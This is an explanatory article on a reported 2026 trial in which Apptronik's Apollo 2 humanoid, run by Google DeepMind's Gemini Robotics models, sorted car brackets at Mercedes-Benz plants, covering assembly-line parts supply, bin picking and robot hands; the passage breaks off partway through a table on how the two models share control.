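# The Apollo 2 humanoid robot trial with Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

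## The trial and the companies behind it

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that humanoid robots had worked on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. The Texan company Apptronik makes the robot, Apollo 2, and Google's AI models controlled it. The robots took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers for the people who assemble the cars. DeepMind gave their success rate as 96%. Carmakers have used robots for decades, but mostly fixed arms that repeat one programmed movement inside a closed cell. A humanoid has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is designed to work in spaces built for people, so that a factory does not have to rearrange its shelves and aisles.

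### The announcement

The factory result came out as part of a product launch. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presented a new AI model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, it can turn a picture of a bin and an instruction to lift a bracket out of it into motions of the arm and fingers. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the first model in the series in March 2025, which was also a VLA that controlled robots directly. According to Google DeepMind's short product description, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the new model can control many kinds of robot, from tabletop machines to full humanoids.

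According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), an embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, handled the workflow in the plants, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. An embodied reasoning model interprets the scene, plans the steps and tracks progress, but leaves the movements to a VLA. Press reports of the trial don't give a version number for Gemini Robotics ER, so it is not quite clear which version ran in the factories. The obvious candidate is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) had released on 30 July.

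The launch also included laboratory figures, which are easy to confuse with the factory one. DeepMind evaluated the new VLA on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and handling a laboratory pipette. According to Gasgoo, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% rise in the success rate could mean an increase from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%, and the press reports do not give the underlying rates. Readers therefore cannot use the laboratory figures to interpret the 96% or to work out how fast Apollo 2 sorted brackets at Mercedes-Benz.

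Gasgoo's launch date of 12 November cannot be right. DeepMind's post is dated 10 November, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a report for China's STAR Market Daily, covered the launch on the morning of the 11th.

The trial probably took place in summer or autumn 2026. *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, in the Slovene magazine Monitor, describes it as a test that Google already had behind it, so it had ended, or at least produced its result, by the time of the launch. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the robot's public debut on 2 July 2026, and at the end of that month DeepMind was still presenting the previous VLA, Gemini Robotics 2. The start date is only an inference from these events, since companies often run robots and models in private for months before they show them.

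### A proof of concept on working lines

The robots' job was to pick brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the line needed them, and place each in the matching container. The industry calls this kind of work kitting, which means gathering the parts an assembly worker will need into one container (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

Abel, Gasgoo and 宋 all call the trial a proof of concept, meaning a trial meant to show that something can be done, before anyone commits to using it routinely. Monitor calls it a "pilot". Mercedes-Benz had to provide a place on the line and parts to sort, but the term "proof of concept" doesn't imply that it ordered robots or planned to keep them. Gasgoo also writes that DeepMind "deployed" the robots on Mercedes production lines, which could be misread to mean that the carmaker had put them into regular use.

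The setting still matters, because a robot that performs well in its maker's laboratory can do worse in a plant, where the light, bins and parts differ from those it trained on. Monitor and Abel both describe the lines as working ones, but it is unclear from the press reports how much depended on the robot. Assembly workers may have fitted brackets from its containers into customers' cars, a person may have checked every container first, or the robot may have filled spare containers next to the real process. A mistake would reach the assembly line in the first case but would not affect production in the last.

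The same reports mention only arms and hands. Google DeepMind advertises the new VLA as able to control a humanoid's whole body, "from feet to fingertips", and to make it step, squat and bend. It is unclear from the reports whether Apollo 2 did any of that in the plants or stood in one place and reached, which makes it hard to judge whether the job needed a humanoid at all.

### How the three companies came to work together

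Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz signed an agreement in 2024 to try Apollo, the predecessor of Apollo 2, in Mercedes-Benz factories, and the carmaker later tested Apollo at its Berlin-Marienfelde site. Apptronik also began a partnership with DeepMind in 2024. Google and Mercedes-Benz both invested in Apptronik in 2025.

Apptronik and DeepMind were working closely by the summer of 2026. Abdullahi reported that Apptronik had opened Robot Park, a site in Austin where it collects real-world data for training humanoids with DeepMind. Later in July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described Gemini Robotics 2 controlling Apollo's five-fingered hand, which has 22 joints, to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. The two companies therefore had at least one earlier generation of the software to learn from in the factory trial, and a carmaker that connected a different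 humanoid to the same VLA might not get the same result as quickly.

Apptronik does not have exclusive access to the model. Abel names Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics among the other robotics partners that receive it, and adds that there is no public version, price or release date. So for now, outsiders such as university laboratories and rival carmakers cannot repeat the bracket task with Gemini Robotics 2.5 to check the result unless the companies that reported it cooperate.

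### What the investments mean for the result

All three companies benefit from good trial figures. Google supplies the models and owns part of Apptronik, which makes the robot and wants to sell more of them. A customer like Mercedes-Benz would normally have reason to scrutinize a supplier's figures, but Mercedes-Benz has also invested in Apptronik.

There is no sign that anyone miscounted to reach the 96% figure, and Mercedes-Benz has a strong interest in accuracy because a robot that delivers wrong brackets or holds up a line costs it money every day. The partners' shared interest is more likely to have affected choices made before and after the counting. They chose the task and the reporting period, decided what counted as a success, and could decide whether to publish at all. If the robots had managed 70%, the launch post might well have featured a different demonstration. A single favourable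 figure from partners is decent evidence that the robots can do this job under some conditions, but much weaker evidence of how they would do in an ordinary month.

The figure appeared in Chinese, Slovene, Spanish and English within two weeks, but this coverage does not independently confirm it. 宋 cites DeepMind's official blog for the launch, and Monitor attributes the number to Google. More articles like these would add no evidence, but an outside observer's count would, as would a table of attempts and failures from the companies.

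In 宋's paraphrase, Apptronik's chief executive and co-founder, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after only a few weeks of post-training (further training of a general model on data from a particular robot or task) and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. The second remark implies that Apptronik or DeepMind had first measured the robots somewhere else for comparison. But "slightly" could mean one percentage point or six, and without the earlier figure, readers can't tell how much of the difficulty lay in the task and how much in the factory.

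### What is public and what is not

The published facts are these:

- **Places:** production lines at Sindelfingen and Kecskemét.
- **Robot and models:** Apollo 2, with Gemini Robotics ER tracking the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlling the arms and hands.
- **Task:** picking loose metal brackets and placing them in containers in the line's order.
- **Result:** 96% success, which the press reports give as one figure for both plants.
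- **Status:** proof of concept.

宋 and Monitor list what the companies left out, and the last item below is missing from the press reports as well:

- **Duration:** how long the trial lasted.
- **Amount of work:** how many attempts the robots made and how many parts they sorted.
- **Speed:** how fast they worked, and the pace of the line they were serving.
- **Interventions:** how often a person had to help.
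- **Comparison:** how people perform on the same task.
- **Hardware:** Apollo 2's exact dimensions, performance and price.
- **Scale and dates:** how many robots took part, and when.

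## Putting car parts in the order the assembly line needs

In the trial, Apollo 2 prepared brackets for the people who assemble the cars. Car plants need a lot of this work because one line usually builds many versions of a car, one after another, and each version needs its own variants of many parts. Manufacturers call this mixed-model assembly. A car model can have billions of possible variants, according to Fager (2019), *Materials Handling in Production Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology.

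The simplest way to supply such a line is to put a box of each variant next to the worker who fits it. That works for three kinds of bracket, but with fifty, the boxes take up too much room and the worker spends time walking and searching. Fager gives these as the two typical reasons for having someone else pick the parts in advance, away from the line, so that the assembly worker only has to take the next one.

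*Materials preparation handbook* (Fager, 2018) describes two supply methods that need this advance sorting. One is kitting, where a container might hold a bracket, a sensor and a cover for the same car. The other is sequencing, where the picker arranges parts in the order their cars will arrive, so a tray might hold only brackets, one for each of the next ten cars.

Apollo 2's job sounds at least as much like sequencing as like kitting, the term used in press reports. The robot put the brackets into "sequencing containers", according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Stations often combine the two. *Links between kit quality and kit preparation design* (Fager, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar job, in which the picker prepared a rear-view mirror and a matching cap for each car, and the kits went to the line in sequence, 48 to a carrier.

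### From the bin to the car

Brackets reach the picking area in bulk bins. The plant has already fixed the order of the coming cars, and its computers turn that order into a list of the variant each car needs. The picker reads the next line of the list, takes that variant from its bin and puts it in that car's slot in a tray. When the tray is full, someone pushes it to the line, or a small tugger train takes it there along with other deliveries. For each car, an assembly worker then takes the bracket from the next slot and fits it. Apollo 2's published task covers only moving brackets from the bins to the tray slots.

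It is unclear how much sorting this involved. If each bin held a single variant, the robot had to choose the right bin and take any bracket from it. If the variants lay mixed together, it also had to tell them apart by sight, which could be hard if they differed by one hole or a slightly longer arm. Either way, it had to grasp one loose bracket among many, which is physically difficult for a robot.

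### Takt time and cycle time

Takt time is the time between one car and the next on the assembly line. A plant calculates it by dividing the available working time by the number of cars it has to build, so a shift with 450 working minutes and 450 cars has a takt time of one minute. Cycle time is how long a worker or robot takes to complete its task once. If every car needs one bracket and a single robot supplies them, the robot's average cycle time must not exceed the takt time.

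A stock of filled trays can make up for the time lost to an occasional dropped bracket, but not for a robot that is too slow on average. Suppose the takt time is 60 seconds, the robot needs 70 seconds per bracket, and it starts five cars, or 300 seconds, ahead of the line. It loses 10 seconds on each car, so the lead is gone after 30 cars, or about half an hour.

Pickers at real stations can have little time to spare. Hanson and Medbo (2019), in *Man-hour efficiency of manual kit preparation in the materials supply*, analysed videos of people preparing kits in vehicle and engine production. One picker at a car station supplied 51 kits an hour, or one every 71 seconds. Each kit held nine parts, and each part took 7.2 seconds on average, or 65 seconds per kit. At 8 seconds per part, a kit would have taken 72 seconds and the picker would have fallen behind. Nobody outside the companies can make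 the same calculation for Apollo 2 without its cycle time and the line's takt time.

### One swap, two wrong cars

Working fast is little use if the brackets are in the wrong order. Suppose the next five cars need variants A, C, A, B and C. The table shows a correct tray and two incorrect ones.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Car 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tray | A | C | A | B | C |
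| Brackets for cars 2 and 4 swapped | A | **B** | A | **C** | C |
| Bracket for car 2 skipped, the rest moved up | A | **A** | **B** | **C** | **empty** |

The swapped tray is full and holds the right number of each variant: two As, one B and two Cs. Counting or weighing the brackets would not reveal the mistake, but two cars will get the wrong part. A swap is harmless only when both slots need the same variant. Of the ten possible swaps in a five-slot tray, eight give two cars the wrong part.

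Skipping a bracket can affect more cars. If the robot misses the C for car 2 and puts the next bracket in its slot, every later bracket moves up one slot, and four of the five cars have a wrong or missing part. If each slot is assigned to a particular car, the robot leaves the slot empty after a failed pick, and only that car is affected.

The effect of a wrong part depends on whether the assembly worker notices it. A bracket that does not line up with its bolt holes is easy to spot, and if two brackets were swapped within one tray, the right one is only a couple of slots away. If the right one isn't in the tray, the worker needs a replacement quickly. The mirror station that Fager and colleagues studied was about 150 metres from the line, and an express delivery usually took a couple of minutes. At a takt time of one minute, that is long enough for two more cars to arrive. To avoid stopping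 the line, workers there sometimes took the part from a later car's kit, which left that car short.

A wrong bracket is worse if it fits, because the worker bolts it on and nobody notices until a later station tries to attach something to it or an inspector finds it. By then, workers may have to remove other parts to reach it. Managers at all three stations in the study recognised this risk, though Fager and colleagues found no sign that it had led to such a repair there.

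### How plants prepare parts today

Most of this work is still manual. A picker may follow a paper list, lights on the shelves, spoken instructions in a headset or text in a head-mounted display. Many systems also have the picker confirm each pick by pressing a button, speaking a code or scanning a barcode.

At the mirror station, the picker heard a shelf location and had to say the check code displayed there. Pickers memorized the codes, so they could say the right one while taking the wrong part. The company then gave each location three codes, alternated between them and changed them every two weeks. The picker also scanned each mirror and the compartment it went into, which catches a swap like the one in the table.

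A station for engine covering parts used lights and motion sensors at both the shelves and the kits. Pickers could save time by placing all the parts first and confirming them afterwards, which defeats much of the purpose of confirming. At the third station, for coolant pump parts, the container had slots shaped to fit each type of part. This stopped most mistakes, but pickers could still confuse two variants that fitted the same slot. A tray for brackets of similar shape would have the same weakness.

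All three stations had once used paper lists and reported drastic improvements after replacing them. When the light systems failed and pickers went back to paper, errors rose again. At the two stations where pickers worked on many kits at once, they sometimes put parts in the wrong kit. This couldn't happen at the pump station, where pickers completed one kit at a time.

Checks also take time. *Kit preparation for mixed model assembly* (Fager, Hanson and colleagues, 2019) compared paper lists, lights, voice and head-mounted displays in a realistic laboratory setting. When people prepared several kits together, paper was the fastest because it needed one confirmation per line, while the other systems required one at every shelf location and every container. Voice was slow overall, probably because the walks between picks were too short to fit in the dialogue. In *Augmented reality as a means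 of conveying picking information in kit preparation*, however, Hanson found augmented reality considerably better than paper for batches. The number of confirmations may account for the difference.

Plants can also automate the picking. Usually, a robot arm stands on a fixed base beside the bin, with a camera pointed down into the bin. Software finds a part that the gripper can reach, and the arm moves it to a tray. Engineers have to bring the bins and trays to the arm and keep people out of its way. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm designed to work close to people. *Modelling time efficiency of cobot-supported kit preparation* (2020) uses a mathematical model to estimate cycle times for a cobot that helps prepare batches of kits, so its estimates are weaker evidence than timings from a working station.

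A mobile picking robot has its arm mounted on a driverless wheeled base, so it can travel along the shelves. Some plants automate only the travel. At one station in Hanson and Medbo's study, an automated vehicle moved the kits while a person picked the parts.

### How fast and how accurately people pick

Hanson and Medbo collected 15 cases from eight plants in five countries in Europe, Asia and South America. For each, they logged a video of one picker, divided the work into 20 activities, and divided the total time by the number of parts picked. The result includes walking, handling packaging and dealing with the information system as well as the grasp itself. The average ranged from 2.9 to 22.4 seconds per part, with a median of 7.2. These five cases show the spread:

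| Product | Seconds per part | Parts per kit | Kits per hour | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 2.9 | 39 | 19 | Lights |
| Car | 4.5 | 10 | 30 | None; every kit the same |
| Car | 7.2 | 9 | 51 | Lights |
| Car | 10.7 | 2 | 22 | Voice |
| Car | 22.4 | 2 | 30 | Voice |

Much of the difference comes from the layout. The fastest picker took small, easily grasped parts from closely packed shelves and put them in a cart pushed along the way. The slowest had to walk 2 to 10 metres between the shelves and a stationary rack, for only two parts per kit. Someone standing between a bin of brackets and a tray would hardly walk, so a fair human comparison for Apollo 2 is probably nearer the fast end of the range, even though the bracket job involves few parts per car. Loose brackets might slow people down too. In the six cases where Hanson and Medbo rated the parts as difficult to grasp,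 the times ran from 4.5 to 18.2 seconds.

The study is good evidence of what is normal in the industry, but not of what any one station can do. The researchers and the companies checked that each video was representative, but a single picker may be unusually quick or slow. The times also come from short recordings, so they don't show how pace changes over a shift.

Reliable figures for error rates are harder to find. Fager and colleagues report that the company division that ran the mirror station, which had about 20 kit preparation processes, averaged 22 errors per million parts picked, or about one in 45,000. At that rate, a line that builds a car a minute and fits one such part to each would have one reported error in roughly 750 hours of production.

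The true error rate is probably higher, because the count includes only mistakes that someone at the assembly line detects and the team leader reports. At the engine covering station, managers considered their records unreliable because team leaders usually fetched the right part without filing a report. The pump station kept no error records at all. The researchers also chose stations that had already made significant changes to improve quality. They relied on interviews, records and observation because mistakes were too rare to watch as they happened.

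The robot's 96% success rate equals 40,000 failures per million attempts, which looks poor beside this figure, but the two may count very different things. If the robot dropped a bracket and picked it up again, that might be a failure in the trial, but the plant would not record the same mistake by a person.

### A humanoid, a fixed arm or a robot on wheels

Supporters of humanoids argue that the robots can work in spaces already laid out for people. Austin Technology Incubator's *Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz Enter Commercial Agreement to Pilot Apollo Humanoid Robot* says Apptronik designed the original Apollo for such workplaces. A plant could in principle put the robot where a person stood, without new conveyors or fences, and move it when the next car model changes the layout. If the robot broke down, a person could take over using the same bins and trays, whereas taking over from a fixed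 arm can be awkward because the cell is built around it.

The better argument, I think, is about the rest of the job.

At all 15 stations that Hanson and Medbo studied, the picker had other duties, such as handling packaging, ordering more parts, doing paperwork or assembling small components. Each station stocked between 17 and 216 different part numbers, often too many for one fixed arm to reach. If an arm only picks, a person still has to do everything else, so the plant may save little labour.

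Mercedes-Benz has described a similarly broad role for Apollo. The robot could do initial quality checks and carry parts or modules to the line for skilled staff to assemble, according to Metalworking News' *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network*. The trade magazine Assembly quotes Burzer, a Mercedes-Benz executive, calling the aim a "flexible, intelligent assistance system for production". A robot that did several such jobs in a shift could be worth having even if it were slower at each than a specialist.

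The argument for a fixed arm is that picking from a bin into a tray doesn't require much of this flexibility when both stay in the same place. A bolted base doesn't sway or need to balance, so the arm can usually move faster and more precisely. It also has fewer joints to buy and maintain, which tends to make each part cheaper to pick. Rebuilding the workstation may not be a great obstacle either, since 14 of the 15 picking areas in Hanson and Medbo's study covered 35 square metres or less. German carmakers also have plenty of experience with such equipment. Almost half of the industrial robots in the European Union are in Germany, according to *Robotics, Automation*, a page from GTAI, the country's trade and investment agency.

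Where the robot has to move around, wheels are a serious alternative to legs because factory floors are mostly flat. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that no single robot suits every task, that a wheeled robot excels indoors, and that a humanoid may excel on uneven terrain. Legs would be better for steps, kerbs and cramped corners, but a plant that already runs tugger trains and carts has clear routes for wheels.

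A plant also doesn't need a humanoid to use the new AI models. The Next Web reported that the previous VLA model could already control simple two-fingered grippers on other robots. According to NASA's *Industrial Productivity*, even the first Apollo could work without legs, as a mounted torso. A pair of arms on a wheeled base might offer most of the humanoid's versatility and have fewer parts that could fail.

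A fixed arm looks like the natural choice for the bracket job alone, provided it can grasp the parts reliably. The humanoid becomes attractive if it can also fetch the next bin, clear away the packaging and take the full tray to the line, but the published results cover none of those tasks.

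## Apollo 2 and the difficulty of picking up loose metal parts

Apptronik builds Apollo 2 with either legs or a wheeled base, and Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* (2026) reported both versions at the July launch. According to Apptronik's product page, *Apollo 2*, legs are for moving through spaces built for people, while wheels offer stability and efficiency in "high-throughput environments". Reports of the Mercedes-Benz trial don't mention which version worked there, so those robots may have had wheels instead of legs.

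They don't describe any walking either, only arm and hand movements. DeepMind has shown Apollo 2 walking, but in a separate demonstration with the previous VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how someone asked the robot to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. Parada added that the robots' movement speed still needed to improve.

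### What Apptronik has published about the robot

Apptronik's page describes Apollo 2's features at length but gives few numbers. The company designed the robot's actuators, the motor units that move its joints, for an energy efficiency above 90%. A chest display shows the robot's status, battery level and task progress, and the robot can speak and listen. The page mentions "perception systems" without listing the cameras or other sensors.

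Apptronik says swappable batteries help the robot achieve "7x22" operation, presumably 22 hours a day, seven days a week, but doesn't say how long one battery lasts. The robot can also charge during pauses or run from a cable. If it stands at the same bin all day, it could stay plugged in, and battery life wouldn't matter.

The product page gives no height, weight or payload, and Apptronik doesn't seem to have published them since the trial. Monitor's figures are for the first Apollo, which was 173 cm tall, weighed 73 kg, could lift 25 kg and ran for four hours on a battery. Apptronik originally meant that robot to move cases and totes, according to *Apptronik’s Apollo is the latest humanoid robot to beat Tesla to market*, so its payload mattered more than it would for handling brackets.

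*Welcome, Apollo 2!*, a page from the third-party directory Humanoid.Guide, lists a height of 173 cm, a weight of 75 kg, a payload of 25 kg and a top speed of 5 km/h. The directory's main entry for the robot, *Apollo 2*, is labelled "Not Verified". The height and payload are the same as the first Apollo's, so they may have been copied from it.

Apptronik's page doesn't give the reach of the arms, the speed and precision of the hands, or the resolution of the cameras, numbers that would be more useful for judging how well the robot can pick up brackets.

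### The SharpaWave hand

Monitor reports that Apollo 2 uses SharpaWave hands, made by the robotics company Sharpa, which each have five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way something can move. A simple two-finger gripper has one, since its jaws only open and close. A loose bracket in a bin has six, because it can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. Engineers call the bracket's combined position and orientation its pose.

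A hand can have more joints than degrees of freedom. Each finger of a rival product has four joints but only three degrees of freedom, because the two joints nearest the tip move together, according to Shadow Robot's specification, *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2025). The SharpaWave has no such coupling. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), a study that used the hand on a different robot, describes it as human-sized, with 22 separately controllable joints.

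The directory lists 12 degrees of freedom "in the hands" for Apollo 2, whereas two SharpaWave hands have 44, probably because the robot can be fitted with different hands. Humanoid.Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind ran Apollo 2 with both SharpaWave hands and hands from another maker, Inspire. The robots in the plants presumably had SharpaWave hands, though the trial reports describe these hands as part of Apollo 2 in general.

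Each SharpaWave fingertip also contains a touch sensor based on a small camera. Touch could help in a bin, where the hand often blocks the robot's view of the part it is grasping. However, *SALA* (2026), which used these hands on a wheeled humanoid, left the touch signals out of its control model, as did the study that described the 22 separate joints. It is unclear whether the robot used touch in the Mercedes-Benz trial.

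### One pick, from the bin to the slot

Suppose the robot has to fill the next slot in the tray from a bin of loose variant C brackets. Industrial systems usually divide the pick between several programs, while a VLA goes from camera images to movements more directly. The physical problems are much the same for both.

The robot first has to find a bracket it can reach. Many systems use a depth camera, which can estimate distance by comparing two views of the same spot. Reflections on shiny metal shift with the viewpoint, which disrupts this comparison and leaves holes or false bumps in the robot's 3D picture of the bin. *ROBOCYCLE* (2026) reports that a two-armed recycling robot grasped objects in about 90% of 100 trials, and attributes the failures mainly to sensor noise on highly reflective surfaces.

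Parts also hide one another's edges. In *Pickalo*, a study of picking small metal parts, Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2026) found that their software could mistake the sides of neighbouring parts for the sides of a buried one, and so place the buried part too close to the camera. A robot reaching for that position would close its fingers in the wrong place, so the researchers added a filter to discard such estimates.

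The next step is to choose a grasp. Two fingertips hold a part securely if they press on opposite surfaces and the line between them is nearly perpendicular to both. The permitted deviation is the arctangent of the friction coefficient, which measures how well the two materials grip each other. Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026), in *Picking Bins Empty*, assumed a coefficient of 0.9 for jaws covered in a flexible material, which allows about 42 degrees. If oil on the metal reduced it to 0.2, the limit would be about 11 degrees, and many grasps judged secure at 0.9 would slip. Their system also favours grasps near the part's centre of gravity, so that the part doesn't twist when lifted.

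The hand may be unable to reach a good grasp because the bin wall or another bracket is in the way. *OmniDex* (2026), a study of multi-fingered grasping in clutter, found that among planned grasps that failed its collision check, the hand hit the surface under the object in 61% and a neighbouring object in 39%. A thin bracket lying flat on the bottom of a bin is awkward to pick up because the fingertips need to get around or under its edge, where they can hit the bottom of the bin.

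When the fingers close, the bracket may slip or rotate. OmniDex found that only 4% of the grasps that failed to hold the object did so because the fingers made too little contact. In the other 96%, the fingers made contact but the grasp was unstable. Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists a fingertip strength of over 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms, so more force would probably not help much with a bracket, and where the fingers press is likely to matter more.

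When the robot lifts the bracket, others can come with it. Brackets often have holes and bent ends that hook into each other, and two identical ones can nest so closely that they look like one from above. A second bracket does no harm if it falls back into the bin, but if it falls into another slot in the tray, a different car could get the wrong part. Töper and colleagues used an electric gripper that measures the distance between its jaws after each attempt, which shows whether the part has slipped out. The same measurement might reveal two flat parts pinched together, but not a second part hanging from the first. The robot could shake the extra part loose or put both back and try again.

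The robot may also have to turn the bracket, and a camera-based estimate of its orientation can be badly wrong. Some parts look almost the same when flipped, with only a groove or a dent to distinguish the two ends. *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty* (2025) examined an existing bin-picking system that misjudged which way round two such parts lay in 86.4% and 53.8% of cases. The system needed a slow second check of the part in the gripper and, for one of the parts, a further check in a fixture. The paper's own method made no wrong predictions on the test parts, but only because it gave no answer when the view was ambiguous. For one part, the method determined which way round the part lay 87% of the time, but its complete pose only 4.5% of the time.

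It is unclear whether the brackets at Mercedes-Benz had to be placed in their containers in a particular orientation. If not, the robot could skip turning them, and the task would be considerably easier.

A bracket that shifts in the hand as the fingers close will arrive at the slot crooked and may catch on the edge. ROBOCYCLE had a similar problem when one arm held a bottle and the other unscrewed the cap. That stage succeeded 84.3% of the time, and most failures came from slight misalignments in the initial grasp. The fingers also need room to open when they release the bracket, which can hook onto one of them as the hand withdraws.

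Finally, the robot has to check that exactly one bracket of the right variant is in the right slot. It can try again if it notices an empty slot, but any wrong or extra bracket it misses goes to the line.

Small risks of failure at each step add up over a pick. If a pick has seven steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the pick succeeds about 93% of the time. To reach 96% without retries, each step would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

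### How well other robots do it

Pickalo is a useful comparison because it used fairly ordinary equipment to pick small metal objects from densely filled standard industrial boxes. Tarsi and colleagues used a standard robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a consumer depth camera on its wrist. The software cleaned up the depth images with a neural network, combined estimates from several viewpoints, and then chose among grasps calculated beforehand from a computer model of the part. It favoured parts near the top of the pile and grasps from straight above.

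In 30-minute runs, the arm made up to 600 picks an hour, or one every six seconds, and 96% to 99% of its grasps succeeded. So a two-finger gripper in a laboratory has already matched or beaten the figure from the Mercedes-Benz trial, at least for picking. The tasks aren't identical, because Pickalo's figure counts successful grasps and doesn't cover putting different variants into a tray in the line's order. At 600 picks an hour, it also implies between 6 and 25 failed grasps an hour, which is tolerable only if the robot can recover by itself.

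Full bins are also easier to pick from than nearly empty ones. Töper and colleagues, several of whom work for Mercedes-Benz in Sindelfingen, argue that factories still make limited use of bin picking largely because robots can't reliably empty a bin without help. As the bin empties, the remaining parts often lie in corners where a gripper has little room. The robot may then detect a part but have no usable grasp for it, which the researchers call a deadlock.

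One remedy, tested on three car parts with a two-finger gripper, combines a database of grasps with a neural network. The robot first checks the database for a grasp that suits the part. If none is usable, the network proposes new ones from the 3D picture. The network also takes over when the system can't estimate a part's pose reliably, and as a last resort it searches for a grasp on anything left in the bin. This raised the bin clearance rate, a measure of how completely the robot empties the bin, from 50.9% to 100%.

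The robot also learns from its own attempts. It records each grasp's successes and failures and uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval as an optimistic estimate of the true success rate. A grasp that has worked 9 times out of 10 scores about 0.98, while one that has worked 90 times out of 100 scores about 0.94, because more attempts leave less uncertainty. The robot therefore tries the less-tested grasp again. Grasps that have never failed rank highest, and among these the robot prefers the one with the most successes.

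The reports from the Mercedes-Benz trial don't mention whether Apollo 2 emptied its bins or whether someone refilled them while they were still fairly full, which could make a large difference. In Töper and colleagues' tests, a system of the kind factories use today performed far worse at clearing a bin than the 96% from the humanoid trial might suggest.

Results also vary widely with the part. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026) revisited two parts from a robotics competition in which teams had to move objects from a bin to a kitting tray. The teams' average success rate was 10% with a drive shaft and 1.6% with a pulley. The new system placed each part in the correct position and orientation in 10 out of 10 attempts. This is a small test, and a system that succeeds 75% of the time would pass it about once in 18 tries. Still, engineers can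 make a part manageable by designing for it, even if most teams have failed with it.

### Five fingers, two fingers or suction

A two-finger gripper is probably enough for a simple bracket. Sheet metal has flat, parallel faces that suit two jaws, and narrow jaws fit into gaps where a whole hand would not. The software also has far fewer movements to choose from. Fabbaloo's *SharpaWave* presents the hand's 22 degrees of freedom as a way to do complex manipulation and not just "pick-and-place", but most of the bracket job is pick-and-place.

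Research results for multi-fingered hands are also generally worse than Pickalo's. *T(R,O) Grasp++* (2026) reports success rates of 85% and 82% for two hands grasping everyday objects in cluttered boxes and on tables. *AutoDex* (2026) recorded 3,593 grasps to collect training data, and 75.7% succeeded with an Inspire hand but only 39.4% with an Allegro hand. These experiments used other hands and many different objects, so they are weak evidence about a SharpaWave that handles the same few brackets all day. *AutoDex* also found that the robot succeeded 76% of the time when it reused grasps that had already worked physically, compared with 34% for grasps screened only by a computer model.

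The best reason to use fingers on a bracket is that a dexterous hand can rotate the part between its thumb and fingers, whereas a two-finger gripper may have to put it down and pick it up again. Fingers could also push a neighbouring bracket aside before grasping. How well this works depends heavily on the thumb. *HRDexDB* (2026), a collection of human and robot grasps, reports that the limited thumb movement of Inspire hands made some pinch grasps hard to reproduce, even when an experienced person controlled the hand.

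Suction is even simpler, if the bracket suits it. A suction cup needs access to only one side of the part, so it can lift a flat piece from a corner where jaws don't fit. But the cup needs a smooth patch large enough to seal against, and a small bracket may be mostly holes and bends. The press reports don't give the size or shape of the Mercedes-Benz brackets, so it is hard to tell whether suction was an option.

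DeepMind could test much of this itself, since Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 works with both five-fingered hands and two-finger grippers. Picking brackets from the same bin with each would show whether the extra fingers helped, but the trial reports don't include this comparison.

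## How two AI models share control of the robot

In the Mercedes-Benz trial, one model tracked the workflow and a vision-language-action (VLA) model moved Apollo 2's arms and hands. Many humanoids divide the work this way, which SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) calls a dual-system architecture.

Control is split between two models mainly for speed. An embodied reasoning (ER) model has to read instructions, interpret video and work out what to do after a mistake. *Gemini Robotics*, the technical report on the first version, notes that models large enough to do this well are often slow and need special hardware. But a hand closing on a bracket needs new commands many times a second. So the ER model makes the few decisions in each pick, such as which variant comes next, and the vision-language-action (VLA) model produces the movements.

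The split also lets developers replace one model and keep the other. Google says its latest ER model, ER 2, can hand the movements over to any VLA.

### One bracket, from the order list to the next instruction

宋 and 凤凰网 report what each model did and that the robot picked in the line's order, but not what passed between the models. Earlier models give a fair idea of that exchange. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, explained that the ER model gave the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step. Google DeepMind (2026) lists the inputs of a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, as text, images and readings from the robot's joints, and its output as numerical robot actions. ER 2 tracks progress from a continuous video feed. The table combines these accounts into a probable sequence for a case where slot 2 of the tray needs a variant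 C bracket.

| Step | What probably happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order list | The ER model receives the next item: variant C for slot 2 | Inferred; the reports confirm only that the robot picked in the line's order |
| Instruction | The ER model tells the VLA to put a C bracket in slot 2 | Inferred from version 1.5 |
| Camera images | The VLA receives new images, the instruction and the joint readings | Inferred from On-Device |
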